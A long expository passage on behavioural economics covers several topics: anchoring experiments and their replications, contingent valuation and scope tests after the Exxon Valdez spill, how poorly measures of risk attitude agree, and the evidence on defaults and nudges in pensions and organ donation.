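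In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who had considered 10 cents. This difference was about half the original one and could have been due to chance. But the psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who run the Data Colada blog, objected to reading the result as a failed replication. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), they calculated that the data were also compatible with a percentage effect larger than the original. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them.

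A later experiment at the University of Amsterdam is harder to dismiss as too small. Each of 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, and said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price. Those with above-median rolls then asked for an average of €6.07 for the bottle and the rest asked for €5.79, a difference that was not statistically significant.

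The dice matter because participants might take other anchors as hints about an item's value. A reasonable person could respond to such a hint without having unstable preferences, just as they could respond to the wording of a medical treatment's risks. Social security numbers seem to be poor hints, but in one earlier experiment about a third of participants said they found theirs informative. The Amsterdam researchers compared 19 incentivized studies and found that anchors had no effect when participants could plainly see that the numbers were random, but only a few studies met that condition.

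Two results do not fit this explanation well. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, used both social security numbers and computer-generated numbers as anchors with 392 students. They found strong effects on willingness to pay, and the choice of procedure did not account for the differences between earlier studies. Their participants may not have known how the computer picked the numbers, however. Ioannidis (2023), in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, tested the explanation more directly by varying how much people learned about the origin of their anchor. He expected those who knew more to be less affected by it, but they were more affected.

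Anchors also have more effect when they fall among the prices people would ordinarily consider. *Anchoring in Payment* describes 16 field studies in which 21,997 customers could pay whatever they wanted. The effect of changing the anchor depended less on the dollar gap between the two anchors than on how many customers would usually pay an amount between them. If most people pay between $2 and $6, raising the anchor from $2 to $6 should change payments more than raising it from $50 to $90.

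### How large is the effect now?

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price, which means that anchors account for about 7% of the variation in people's prices. The average correlation was 0.21 for explicitly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the good. Using real money made no clear difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger meta-analysis, found much stronger anchoring in judgements generally, but it also found reduced or null effects with random numbers.

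The Amsterdam comparison also separated familiar goods from unfamiliar ones. For familiar goods such as wine and chocolate, Ariely and colleagues' students with above-median anchors had bid 71% more than the others. Most later experiments with real stakes found differences between zero and about 45%. For unfamiliar goods such as noises and foul drinks, the original team had mostly found differences of more than 60%, but no other team found more than about 35%. The Amsterdam researchers concluded that anchors affect unfamiliar goods more, as one would expect if people have vaguer preferences about them. That conclusion seems to depend heavily on the original team's experiments. It also depends on how one classifies the goods, since the Amsterdam researchers counted lotteries as unfamiliar, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues chose them partly because people are used to risky choices.

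So the original experiment probably overstated how easily an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for a bottle of wine. But all of these goods are more familiar than one that nobody has ever bought.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Governments sometimes need a monetary value for things without a market, such as an unspoiled coastline. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a programme that would protect such a thing and ask people what they would pay for it. The economist William Desvousges and colleagues published a much-cited example in the early 1990s. They asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds, to stop migratory birds from landing in them and dying. Different people read different numbers of birds:

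| Birds saved | Average WTP |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

Economists call this scope insensitivity. Between the first row and the last, the number of birds rises a hundredfold and the payment rises by 10%. At that rate, the nets would have to save far more birds than exist for WTP to reach $160.

Anchors can change such prices much more than the number of birds did. In a study reported in 1998, Donald Green and colleagues asked visitors to a San Francisco museum what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. Visitors who were first asked whether they would pay $5 offered an average of $20, while those first asked about $400 offered an average of $143. Li and colleagues treat this study as an outlier because its correlation was above 0.8.

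Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found a related problem in 1992. The amount people would pay for something depended on whether they considered it alone or as part of something larger, which they called the embedding effect. They asked people in the Vancouver area what they would pay for one of three things, each of which included the next: better environmental services, better preparation for disasters, and better equipment and staff for rescues. The median answers were $50, $50 and $25. But when people who had priced environmental services divided up their total, the median amount they gave to rescue equipment and staff was $1.

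Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Kahneman and other colleagues later argued that the answers express an attitude. In their account, a person reading about the ponds pictures a bird soaked in oil and names a sum that matches how upset they feel. The picture, and therefore the sum, changes little with the number of birds.

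Ariely and colleagues compared this with experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones. Without a reference tone, the numbers vary greatly from person to person, but the ratio between one person's numbers for two tones is fairly stable. They point out that people ought to know what a dollar is worth in other small pleasures, whereas nobody comes to an experiment knowing what 100 units of loudness sounds like.

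Insensitivity to scope extends beyond good causes to household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. Ariely and colleagues cite an experiment by Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff in which the difference in WTP between a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as large when the same people priced both as when different people priced each. In the noise experiment and Hsee's dictionary study, too, quantity mattered more to people when they had another quantity to compare it with.

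### The Exxon Valdez and the scope test

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Most Americans would never visit the polluted coast, but many cared about it, and the State of Alaska wanted to include this concern in its claim for damages. It hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson to survey households across the country. The median household would pay about $31 for a programme to prevent a similar spill, or about $2.8 billion for the whole population. Exxon also hired economists and paid for much of the early research critical of this survey method, including the survey about birds.

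The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for the rules on damages, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureate economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable. In 1993 the panel concluded that, under strict conditions, they could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court. It said interviewers should remind people of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and should ask them to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost instead of naming a price. The panel also said that a survey would be unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult."

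In practice, researchers tested this by describing a larger programme to one group and a smaller one to another, and checking whether the first group would pay significantly more. Jerry Hausman, an economist who had worked for Exxon, thought this far too easy to pass. He and Peter Diamond argued for an adding-up test, which works like this:

1. One group states its WTP to clean lake A. Suppose the answer is $30.
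2. Another group hears that lake A has been cleaned, that each of them has paid $30 for it, and that lake B is still dirty. They would pay $20 to clean lake B.
3. A third group states its WTP to clean both lakes. The answer should be $50.

The reasoning uses only indifference. A person whose WTP for cleaning lake A is $30 is indifferent between her present situation and having lake A clean with $30 less. If she would then give up a further $20 to have lake B clean too, she is indifferent between having only lake A clean with $30 less and having both lakes clean with $50 less. She must therefore be indifferent between her present situation and having both lakes clean with $50 less. The test allows for her caring less about the second lake and being a little poorer when she pays for it.

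Now suppose the second group would pay $28 and the third group $35. With enough people in the survey, the difference between $30 and $35 would be statistically significant, so the survey would pass the scope test. But it would fail the adding-up test, because the parts are worth $58 in total and the whole only $35. When Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied the adding-up test in 2015 to a well-regarded survey about a polluted river and lake in Oklahoma, the parts added up to about three times the value of the whole.

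### From dubious to hopeless?

In "Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless" (2012), Hausman gave three main reasons for rejecting the method. People promise more in surveys than they actually pay, they ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers vary too little with the scope of what they are valuing. He concluded that respondents make up their answers during the survey, and that a court would do better with no number than with one produced this way. He preferred to leave such decisions to experts and elected governments.

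Carson replied that critics rely too much on a few poor surveys. The Atlanta shoppers, for example, had also read that the birds at risk made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, depending on which of the three versions they saw. Anyone who cared about the survival of the population rather than individual birds could reasonably have valued the three programmes almost equally. In Carson's view, most carefully designed surveys pass the scope test. But a 2012 review by Desvousges and colleagues found that, of about 110 studies, only a little over a third clearly passed and around half had mixed results.

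He also had evidence that the general level of the answers is not arbitrary. In 1996 he and colleagues collected 616 comparisons between contingent valuations and estimates from people's behaviour, such as how far they travel to go fishing. The survey values were about 11% lower on average, which is a good reply to the claim that people always exaggerate. But the comparisons cover goods that people use, and so have some experience of giving up other things for. No similar check exists for what someone in Ohio would pay to protect an Alaskan coast she will never see.

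The adding-up test has its own problem, because people in the second group have to believe that lake A is already clean and that they have paid for it, and a survey can't make this true. But values also fail to add up outside surveys. In 1997 Ian Bateman and colleagues sold people real vouchers for parts of a restaurant meal, and found that people valued the parts separately at more than the whole. Vague descriptions or imaginary money can't easily explain this result.

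### How much sensitivity is enough?

In 1994 members of the NOAA panel explained that they had wanted responses to scope to be plausible, not merely large enough to detect. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because economic theory barely constrains how fast WTP should rise. A person might care a great deal about saving some birds and very little about saving more. She might even want only to contribute to a good cause, in which case paying $80 whatever the number could be a stable preference, though not one about the number of birds.

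A survey on the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill in the Gulf of Mexico, published in 2017, illustrates the difficulty. Richard Bishop and colleagues (including Carson) asked American households to vote on a one-time tax to prevent a similar spill. Those who read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation were willing to pay $136 on average. Those who also read about harm to dolphins, corals, young fish and sea turtles were willing to pay $153 on average, which implies a total of $17.2 billion.

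Households were therefore willing to pay more to prevent more damage, as expected. But preventing the additional harm added only $17 per household, an eighth of the value of preventing the rest. To apply the adding-up test, the researchers would have had to ask another group how much they would pay to prevent only the harm to the dolphins, corals, fish and turtles, after describing the other damage as already prevented. An answer near $17 would make the $153 much more convincing, while one near $100 would suggest that people were mostly reacting to the idea of an oil spill.

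People can make coherent comparisons around an arbitrary price, so the problem that Ariely and colleagues identified remains even when answers are orderly. The business students genuinely preferred the rare wine to the average one, and their digits did not affect that preference. But many of them seemed to have no settled preference between either wine and $25, and a survey can't put a price on anything without that kind of preference.

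We would expect this pattern if preferences are partial, since it is easier to compare two wines with each other than with money. In that case, surveys could still help a government decide whether to spend a fixed budget on dolphins or on birds, as long as each person considers both. They are a much weaker guide to how large the budget should be or how much an oil company owes.

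## One person, many measures of risk attitude

The students who bid on wine may have had no settled price for a bottle, but most people would say they know whether they are cautious or daring. Economists also tend to treat a person's attitude to risk as a lasting trait, and use it to explain who buys shares or becomes self-employed. If they are right, different measures of it should rank people in roughly the same order, and that order should be much the same a few years later.

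### Tasks, self-reports and habits

Psychologists often ask people how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in some part of life such as health or money. They also ask about risky habits such as smoking, drinking and gambling. Economists usually prefer tasks with real payoffs. In the balloon task, for example, each pump of a simulated balloon earns a little more money, but the player loses it all if the balloon bursts.

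Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 people in Innsbruck four popular tasks and paid them for one at random. One was a price list with a single lottery and a series of sure sums. The others worked like this:

- **Bomb task:** A computer collects boxes from a set of 100, one per second, until the participant stops it. Each box is worth €0.50, but one contains a bomb that wipes out all the earnings if the computer has collected it.
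- **Paired lotteries:** In each of ten rows, the participant chooses between a lottery that pays €10 or €8 and one that pays €19.25 or €0.50. Both lotteries in a row have the same chance of paying the higher prize, which rises from 10% to 100% down the list.
- **Single choice:** The participant picks one of six options, from a sure €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing.

Suppose a woman follows expected utility theory and her utility for money is its square root. In the bomb task, she should stop at 33 boxes, while someone who cared only about the average payoff would stop at 50. She should switch to the riskier of the paired lotteries when the chance of the higher prize reaches 70%, and in the single choice she should pick an even chance of €4.50 or €18. The exponent of her utility function determines all three answers. Researchers can therefore infer a range for the exponent from each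 answer and check whether the ranges overlap.

In Innsbruck they overlapped in fewer than half of the comparisons. People's answers varied between tasks about as much as if Holzmeister and Stefan had drawn each answer at random from everyone's answers to that task. But people also rated how risky their own choices were, and these ratings followed the differences between tasks. People seem to have known that they were taking more risk in some tasks than in others, which makes simple confusion a less likely explanation.

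### A day of tests in Basel and Berlin

The most thorough comparison of the three kinds of measure is Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They brought 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 to a laboratory for a day and collected 39 measures from them: 22 self-reports, 9 scores from tasks and 8 measures of risky habits. The table gives the average correlation between two different measures, after adjusting for age, sex and city:

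| | Tasks | Self-reports | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| **Self-reports** | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| **Habits** | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

None of these figures is high, but those for tasks are close to zero. A correlation of 0.08 means that scores on one task account for less than 1% of the variation in scores on another. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from most to least daring on each task, people's average ranks looked almost the same as if the rankings had been random.

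They then looked for a general factor like the one in intelligence research, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Their model divides the variation in each measure into a part shared with all the measures, a part shared with a few similar ones, and a remainder. They found a general factor that appeared in many of the self-reports and in habits such as smoking, but hardly at all in the tasks. The shared parts made up 31% of the variation, and the general factor made up 61% of that, or about 19% of the total.

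This factor was stable over time. When 109 people repeated the tests six months later, their scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores. The average correlation was 0.68 for individual self-report measures, 0.65 for measures of habits and 0.46 for tasks.

In a companion paper, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues concentrated on six of the tasks. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) reports that the tasks agreed no better when Pedroni's team described people's choices with the parameters of expected utility theory or prospect theory, so the analysis did not reveal stable parameters beneath the inconsistent choices. In other studies, estimates of prospect theory's parameters also vary with the method. Pedroni's team further found that people did not consistently follow one theory from task to task, and concluded that risk preferences may be constructed when researchers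 elicit them.

### How much can measurement error explain?

The figures of 0.46 and 0.68 are test-retest reliabilities, which researchers find by measuring the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Random errors lower the reliability. But it depends only on people's positions relative to each other, so everyone becoming more cautious by the same amount would not lower it.

Random errors also lower the correlation between two different measures, because the errors in one have nothing to do with the errors in the other:

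observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Even if an average task and an average self-report measured exactly the same trait, we would expect a correlation of only √(0.46 × 0.68), or 0.56. The actual average was 0.06, and dividing by 0.56 raises it to 0.11. The same correction raises the average correlation between two tasks from 0.08 to 0.17, and between two self-reports from 0.20 to 0.29. These figures are rough because they are based on averages. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose substantially, but the gap between tasks and the other measures remained. If some people's attitudes really changed during the six months, the corrected figures are too high.

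A much larger collection of data gives noise a bigger role. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined surveys that had questioned the same people repeatedly, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents in all. They estimated each measure's reliability separately from any real change over time:

| | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
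|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Habits | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Correlations between different kinds of measure averaged about 0.1 or less. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between tasks from 0.20 to 0.80 (0.20 divided by 0.25), which would mean that tasks mostly measure the same thing, but with a lot of error. The same correction raises a correlation of 0.1 between a task and a self-report to only 0.26. On these figures, error could explain why tasks correlate weakly with one another, but not why they correlate weakly with self-reports.

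The 0.80 is probably too high. The tasks in these surveys were nearly all about money, and if someone answers two similar lottery questions in one sitting, a passing mood or a misunderstanding can make the answers agree. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that the reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the differences in how closely pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures concerned the same part of life, such as health or investment, accounted for 11%.

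Habits also have problems as a measure of risk attitude. Their reliability was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. A smoker may be addicted rather than daring, and someone without a car has no opportunity to drive recklessly.

Tasks are also less stable than self-reports over longer periods. Mata and colleagues estimate that people's choices between lotteries correlate at about 0.2 with their choices five years earlier, though few studies have lasted that long. For self-reports the correlation is about 0.5, and it hardly falls over ten years. That is close to the 0.6 for major personality traits such as extraversion. Even over short periods, stable group averages can hide a lot of individual variation. In *Within-Subject Intra- and Inter-Method Consistency of Two Experimental Risk Attitude Elicitation Methods*, Dulleck (2019) had people complete each of two tasks twice and found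 consistent results for the group but not for individuals.

### Reading the odds and discovering them

Tasks also differ in how people learn the odds. The Innsbruck lotteries stated the probabilities, but a player in the balloon task has to learn them by pumping. People learn many of the risks in their lives from experience too. A parent who looks up a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while a doctor who has given the vaccine for years may never have seen one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, suggest that this difference is one reason doctors and patients disagree.

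They tested the idea with 100 students in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes, before choosing one for a draw that counted. Each point was worth two cents. The percentages show how many students chose the option in the first column, which always had the better average payoff:

| Better on average | Alternative | Read the odds | Sampled |
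|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first two rows are Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem with smaller prizes. Students who read the odds showed the usual shift towards the riskier option, but those who sampled shifted towards the safer one.

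In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the unlikely outcome mattered less. In the four problems with a sure option, sampling changed the share who gambled by between 28 and 52 percentage points, raising it in some problems and lowering it in others. But the average share across the four was 48% for those who read the odds and 56% for those who sampled. A researcher who used only the first problem would conclude that experience makes people bold, but would reach the opposite conclusion from the fifth alone.

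Much of this happens because students drew too few times to see the rare outcome. They typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of missing a 10% outcome in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students who sampled (72%) never saw the 32. The share is higher than 48% partly because some drew fewer than seven times. Of the 19 who saw the 32 less often than expected, only one chose the button that could produce it, compared with four of the other six.

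A student who has seen only zeros from one button is sensible to choose the other. She may have the same preferences as a student who read the odds, and choose differently because she has different information. Only the part of the gap between description and experience that remains after removing such differences in information could be evidence against stable preferences.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) estimated both parts of the description-experience gap from more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The overall gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the definition. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reported a gap of 18.7 points for choices between a risky and a safe option and 7 points for choices between two risky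 ones. In 36% of the sampled problems, people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes.

Some experimenters have reduced or removed this sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times. The remaining gap averaged 14.8 points across their studies, but ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. Two teams told one person the exact frequencies another had seen, and found gaps of only 4.8 and 10 points. However, this method can shrink the gap artificially. If the first person saw only zeros from one button, the second chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 3, and both pick the 3. Wulff and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates, and a gap remained in five of six problems.

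Sampling error explains much of the gap but not all of it. People may give more weight to what they saw last, and a rare outcome is seldom the most recent one. In Haifa, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices and the first half only 59%. But of 21 studies that looked for this pattern, ten found it, nine did not and two found the opposite. Students who sampled also may not have known that the 3 was certain, since they had only seen it come up every time. That could explain why so many gave it up for an 80% chance of 4, but not why so few gave it up for a 10% chance of 32. Rarity cannot fully explain the gap either, because *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports one even when the outcomes were equally likely.

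### Poor instruments, or no single trait?

People may have a general attitude to risk that the tasks are bad at detecting, and Mata and colleagues lean towards this view. Many tasks also test arithmetic, memory or learning. For instance, older people look more daring than younger ones in tasks where players have to learn that a tempting option is a bad one, which may reflect their learning more than their taste for risk. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, asked 97 students in Bari to practise with dice between two rounds of choices. Students who made mistakes in recording their practice results tended to become more cautious afterwards when they chose from lists of paired lotteries, but not when they made a single choice among lotteries.

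Some evidence also suggests that self-reports reflect more than how people like to see themselves. People's descriptions of their own impulsivity, a closely related trait, correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who know them, while their performance on tasks correlates with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Self-reports of such traits also help predict drug use and financial security, though few studies have compared how well self-reports and tasks predict later behavior.

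The other interpretation is that no single quantity underlies all the measures. Frey and colleagues, who did find a general factor, suggest that people construct their preferences in each task from whatever its format and instructions bring to mind. Self-reports would then agree because people recall the same episodes from their lives when answering them. Self-reports agree better than the tasks even though they involve no money. This counts against the explanation, sometimes offered, that the tasks fail because the stakes are low, as they were in Basel and Berlin, where the bonus was small.

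These readings are compatible if they apply to different things. Someone can have a stable and accurate picture of herself as cautious without having decided whether to stop the computer at 30 boxes or 45. The general factor fits her stable self-image, and the near-zero correlations between tasks in the Basel-Berlin study fit her lack of a settled choice. The figures from Bagaïni and colleagues are more consistent with a common attitude behind the tasks, but even that attitude would have little to do with how people describe themselves.

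The difference matters to financial companies, which often use questionnaires to assess their clients' attitudes to risk before selling them investments. The evidence suggests that an adviser can use a good questionnaire to judge which of two clients is more willing to take risks, but it does not show that either client has a settled view on how much of her savings she would risk for an extra 1% a year.

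## Retirement savings defaults and the evidence on nudges

Many employees never decide how much of their pay to save, so they get the default, which is whatever their employer has arranged for people who do nothing. The default can matter a great deal, even though it should hardly matter if people have a settled ranking of the options and can switch easily. Governments have rewritten pension and organ donation laws because defaults can have such large effects.

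### One company's pension plan

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company with a 401(k), a workplace plan in which employees invest part of their pay for retirement. New employees originally had to sign up. In April 1998 the company began enrolling them automatically, with 3% of their pay going into a money market fund, a safe investment with low returns. They could leave the plan or change the contribution rate or fund.

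By the middle of 1999, 49% of employees hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after, who had had less time to join. About three quarters of these new participants contributed exactly 3%, and most of their money stayed in the money market fund. Few earlier participants had picked that combination. The default therefore brought in people who would not have joined by then, but it probably also led some people to save less than they would have chosen.

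### Consenting to donate organs

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent to organ donation in 11 European countries. Consent averaged about 15% in the four countries where people had to register to become donors, and 98% in the seven where the law presumed consent unless people opted out. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of nearly 16 million people, had mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the rate had not changed.

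The 98% consent rate includes everyone who has never thought about organ donation, and consent on paper does not guarantee a donation. Hospitals also need trained staff and a way to match donors with patients, and doctors usually ask the family. Johnson and Goldstein found that opt-out countries had only 16% more actual donors after adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant facilities.

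Even that gap may not be due to the default. Eight of the ten countries with the most deceased donors in 2022 had opt-out systems (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024, *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*), but countries usually make other improvements when they adopt one. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) therefore followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after they switched. Donation had been rising by about 3% a year, and the switch added nothing to that trend. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, a 2025 analysis of countries that switched between 2000 and 2023, found 7% more deceased donors, which could be chance, and 29% fewer living ones. Further experiments suggested that living donation fell because people in an opt-out system think deceased donors already meet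 the need.

Families help explain why consent and donation differ so much. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which runs organ donation in the UK, relatives refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases last year in which the law presumed consent. When relatives knew that the person had decided to donate, almost 90% agreed. They seem to treat a recorded decision as much better evidence of what someone wanted than silence.

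### Why people stay with the default

Researchers usually consider three explanations:

- **Effort and delay:** Changing the default means filling in forms and thinking about old age or death, which people put off.
- **An implied recommendation:** People take the default as advice from whoever set it, a case of the information leakage described earlier.
- **A reference point:** People compare the alternatives with the default, and loss aversion puts them off switching.

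Johnson and Goldstein tested the role of effort in an online experiment. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. Changing the default took one click. When the default was to be a donor, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% when the default was not to be one. With no default, 79% agreed. One click of effort can't explain much of the 40-point gap between the two defaults, though effort may be one reason the gap between real countries was twice as large.

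In 2011 Isaac Dinner, Johnson, Goldstein and Kaiya Liu tried to separate the remaining explanations. Participants imagined that a builder had fitted their house with either ordinary or energy-saving light bulbs, which they could swap for the other kind at no cost. They tended to keep the bulbs already there, and to think first of reasons in favour of them. When the researchers had people think about the other bulb first, the default largely lost its influence. If people had treated the default only as a recommendation, its influence should have persisted, because the builder's choice was the same regardless of which bulb they considered first. The result suggests the default works partly as a starting point for comparison.

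*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, found that an opt-out default raised the share of people choosing an option by about 27 percentage points on average, compared with an opt-in default. Across all the data, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations. It was larger when people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, so both perceptions probably contribute to it. But the results varied widely. Ten of the 58 comparisons showed no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose the option when it was the default.

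### Do nudges work in general?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding any option or changing financial incentives much. Defaults are the best-known kind, and others include reminders and simpler letters. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 200 nudge studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

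That average is too high if journals prefer to publish successes. A small trial can reach statistical significance only if its effect looks large, so when failures stay unpublished, the small trials in print show bigger effects than the large ones. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern but did not adjust most of their results for it. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied several methods of correction at once and combined them, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better:

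| Type of nudge | Original average | Corrected average | Evidence for an average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |
| Information, such as simpler labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strongly against |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderately against |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |

The title is accurate but easy to misread, because a lack of evidence that nudges work on average is not evidence that none work. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. They also found that effects varied between studies by more than chance would produce, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. Goldstein, whose work on organ donation did much to popularize defaults, co-wrote another reply to Mertens, *No reason to expect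 large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022).

Researchers can also avoid publication bias by studying trials that nobody selected for publication. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined the records of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units," teams that run such experiments for governments. The nudges raised the share of people doing what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials from academic journals. Publication bias explains 60–70% of the difference, according to a summary in *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024). An extra 1.4 points can still be worthwhile when the nudge is inexpensive, such as a reworded letter.

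DellaVigna and Linos left out defaults, however, and the evidence for them is stronger. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary so much. Company records are more convincing. At one firm that Choi and colleagues studied, automatic enrolment raised the share of new employees saving in the plan by 72 percentage points as soon as they became eligible. No plausible amount of selective publishing could produce that figure, but it covers only the first months.

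### What is left at retirement

Choi and colleagues studied how much automatic policies add to people's savings in the long run. They examined nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both. (Under automatic escalation, an employee's contribution rises by 1% of pay each year unless she opts out.) They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

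For each person, they calculated how much would remain in the retirement system after she left the company, assuming a 5% annual return, and converted this into the constant savings rate that would have produced the same sum. When they projected forward from the first year, as early research suggested, the policies seemed to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gave 0.6%. For someone earning $40,000, that is $240 a year instead of $1,040.

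Several things account for the fall:

- **Other people catch up.** Employees who have to opt in join later and raise their contributions faster. At one company, automatic enrolment initially raised average contributions by 2.3% of income, but by the end of the first year the gap was 0.6%.
- **Many people reject escalation.** Earlier researchers had reported that 85% accepted it. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees let their contribution rise on the first date, and 29% did on the third.
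- **People change jobs.** Between 43% and 90% of the new employees left within five years, often before they had the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- **They take the money out.** People who left withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. Employers could also close accounts of under $1,000 and send out a cheque, and automatic enrolment creates many small accounts.

Nine companies is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way in each new job and that every employer has the same kind of plan. But other data lead to a similar conclusion. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows participation among opt-in employees climbing from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. Choi and colleagues also cite evidence that people offset about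 a fifth of the pension savings created by automatic enrolment with extra unsecured debt.

### What a default effect says about preferences

Johnson and Goldstein presented their results as a test of whether people construct their preferences. If preferences about organ donation were strong, they argued, the default should have little effect. But people with complete and stable preferences can also show a large default effect if changing the default is a nuisance. For example, an employee might ideally save 2% of her pay. A year at either 0% or 3% would be about $100 worse for her, and changing the rate would cost her $250 in time and bother. She will stay at 0% or 3%, whichever her employer makes the default, though her ranking of the three rates never changes.

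The $250 figure is realistic. The economist Taha Choukhmane estimated a cost of about that size from American pension plans, while earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars. His estimate is lower because, in his model, people who save too little now can make up for it later, so they lose little by waiting.

Since the size of the effect can't settle the question, we can look at what people do when they have to choose, or have had time to. In 2009 Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported on a company that required new employees to say yes or no to its pension plan. Enrolment after three months was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in. Together with the catching up, this suggests that many people who don't sign up want to save but are putting it off. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, likewise cites evidence that the effect of a nudge depends on whether people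 already wanted the option it favours.

Other people seem to have no preference. When Virginia asked residents to decide about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. An employee can also be sure that she wants to save something but have no idea whether to save 3% or 6% of her pay. That would explain why so many of Madrian and Shea's participants stayed at the 3% default, a rate few people had chosen when they had to pick one themselves. People in pension plans therefore seem to have firmer preferences about whether to save than about how much.

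### Nudging people who have not made up their minds

Thaler and Sunstein use findings like these to defend what they call libertarian paternalism. They argue that an employer has to set some default for employees who don't answer, and that any default will influence them. The employer should therefore steer them towards what will make them better off "as judged by themselves," and leave them free to opt out. If employees' choices depend on the default, they may have no preferences for the employer to defer to. It could instead choose the default that most people would pick if they had to decide, or the one that the fewest people opt out of.

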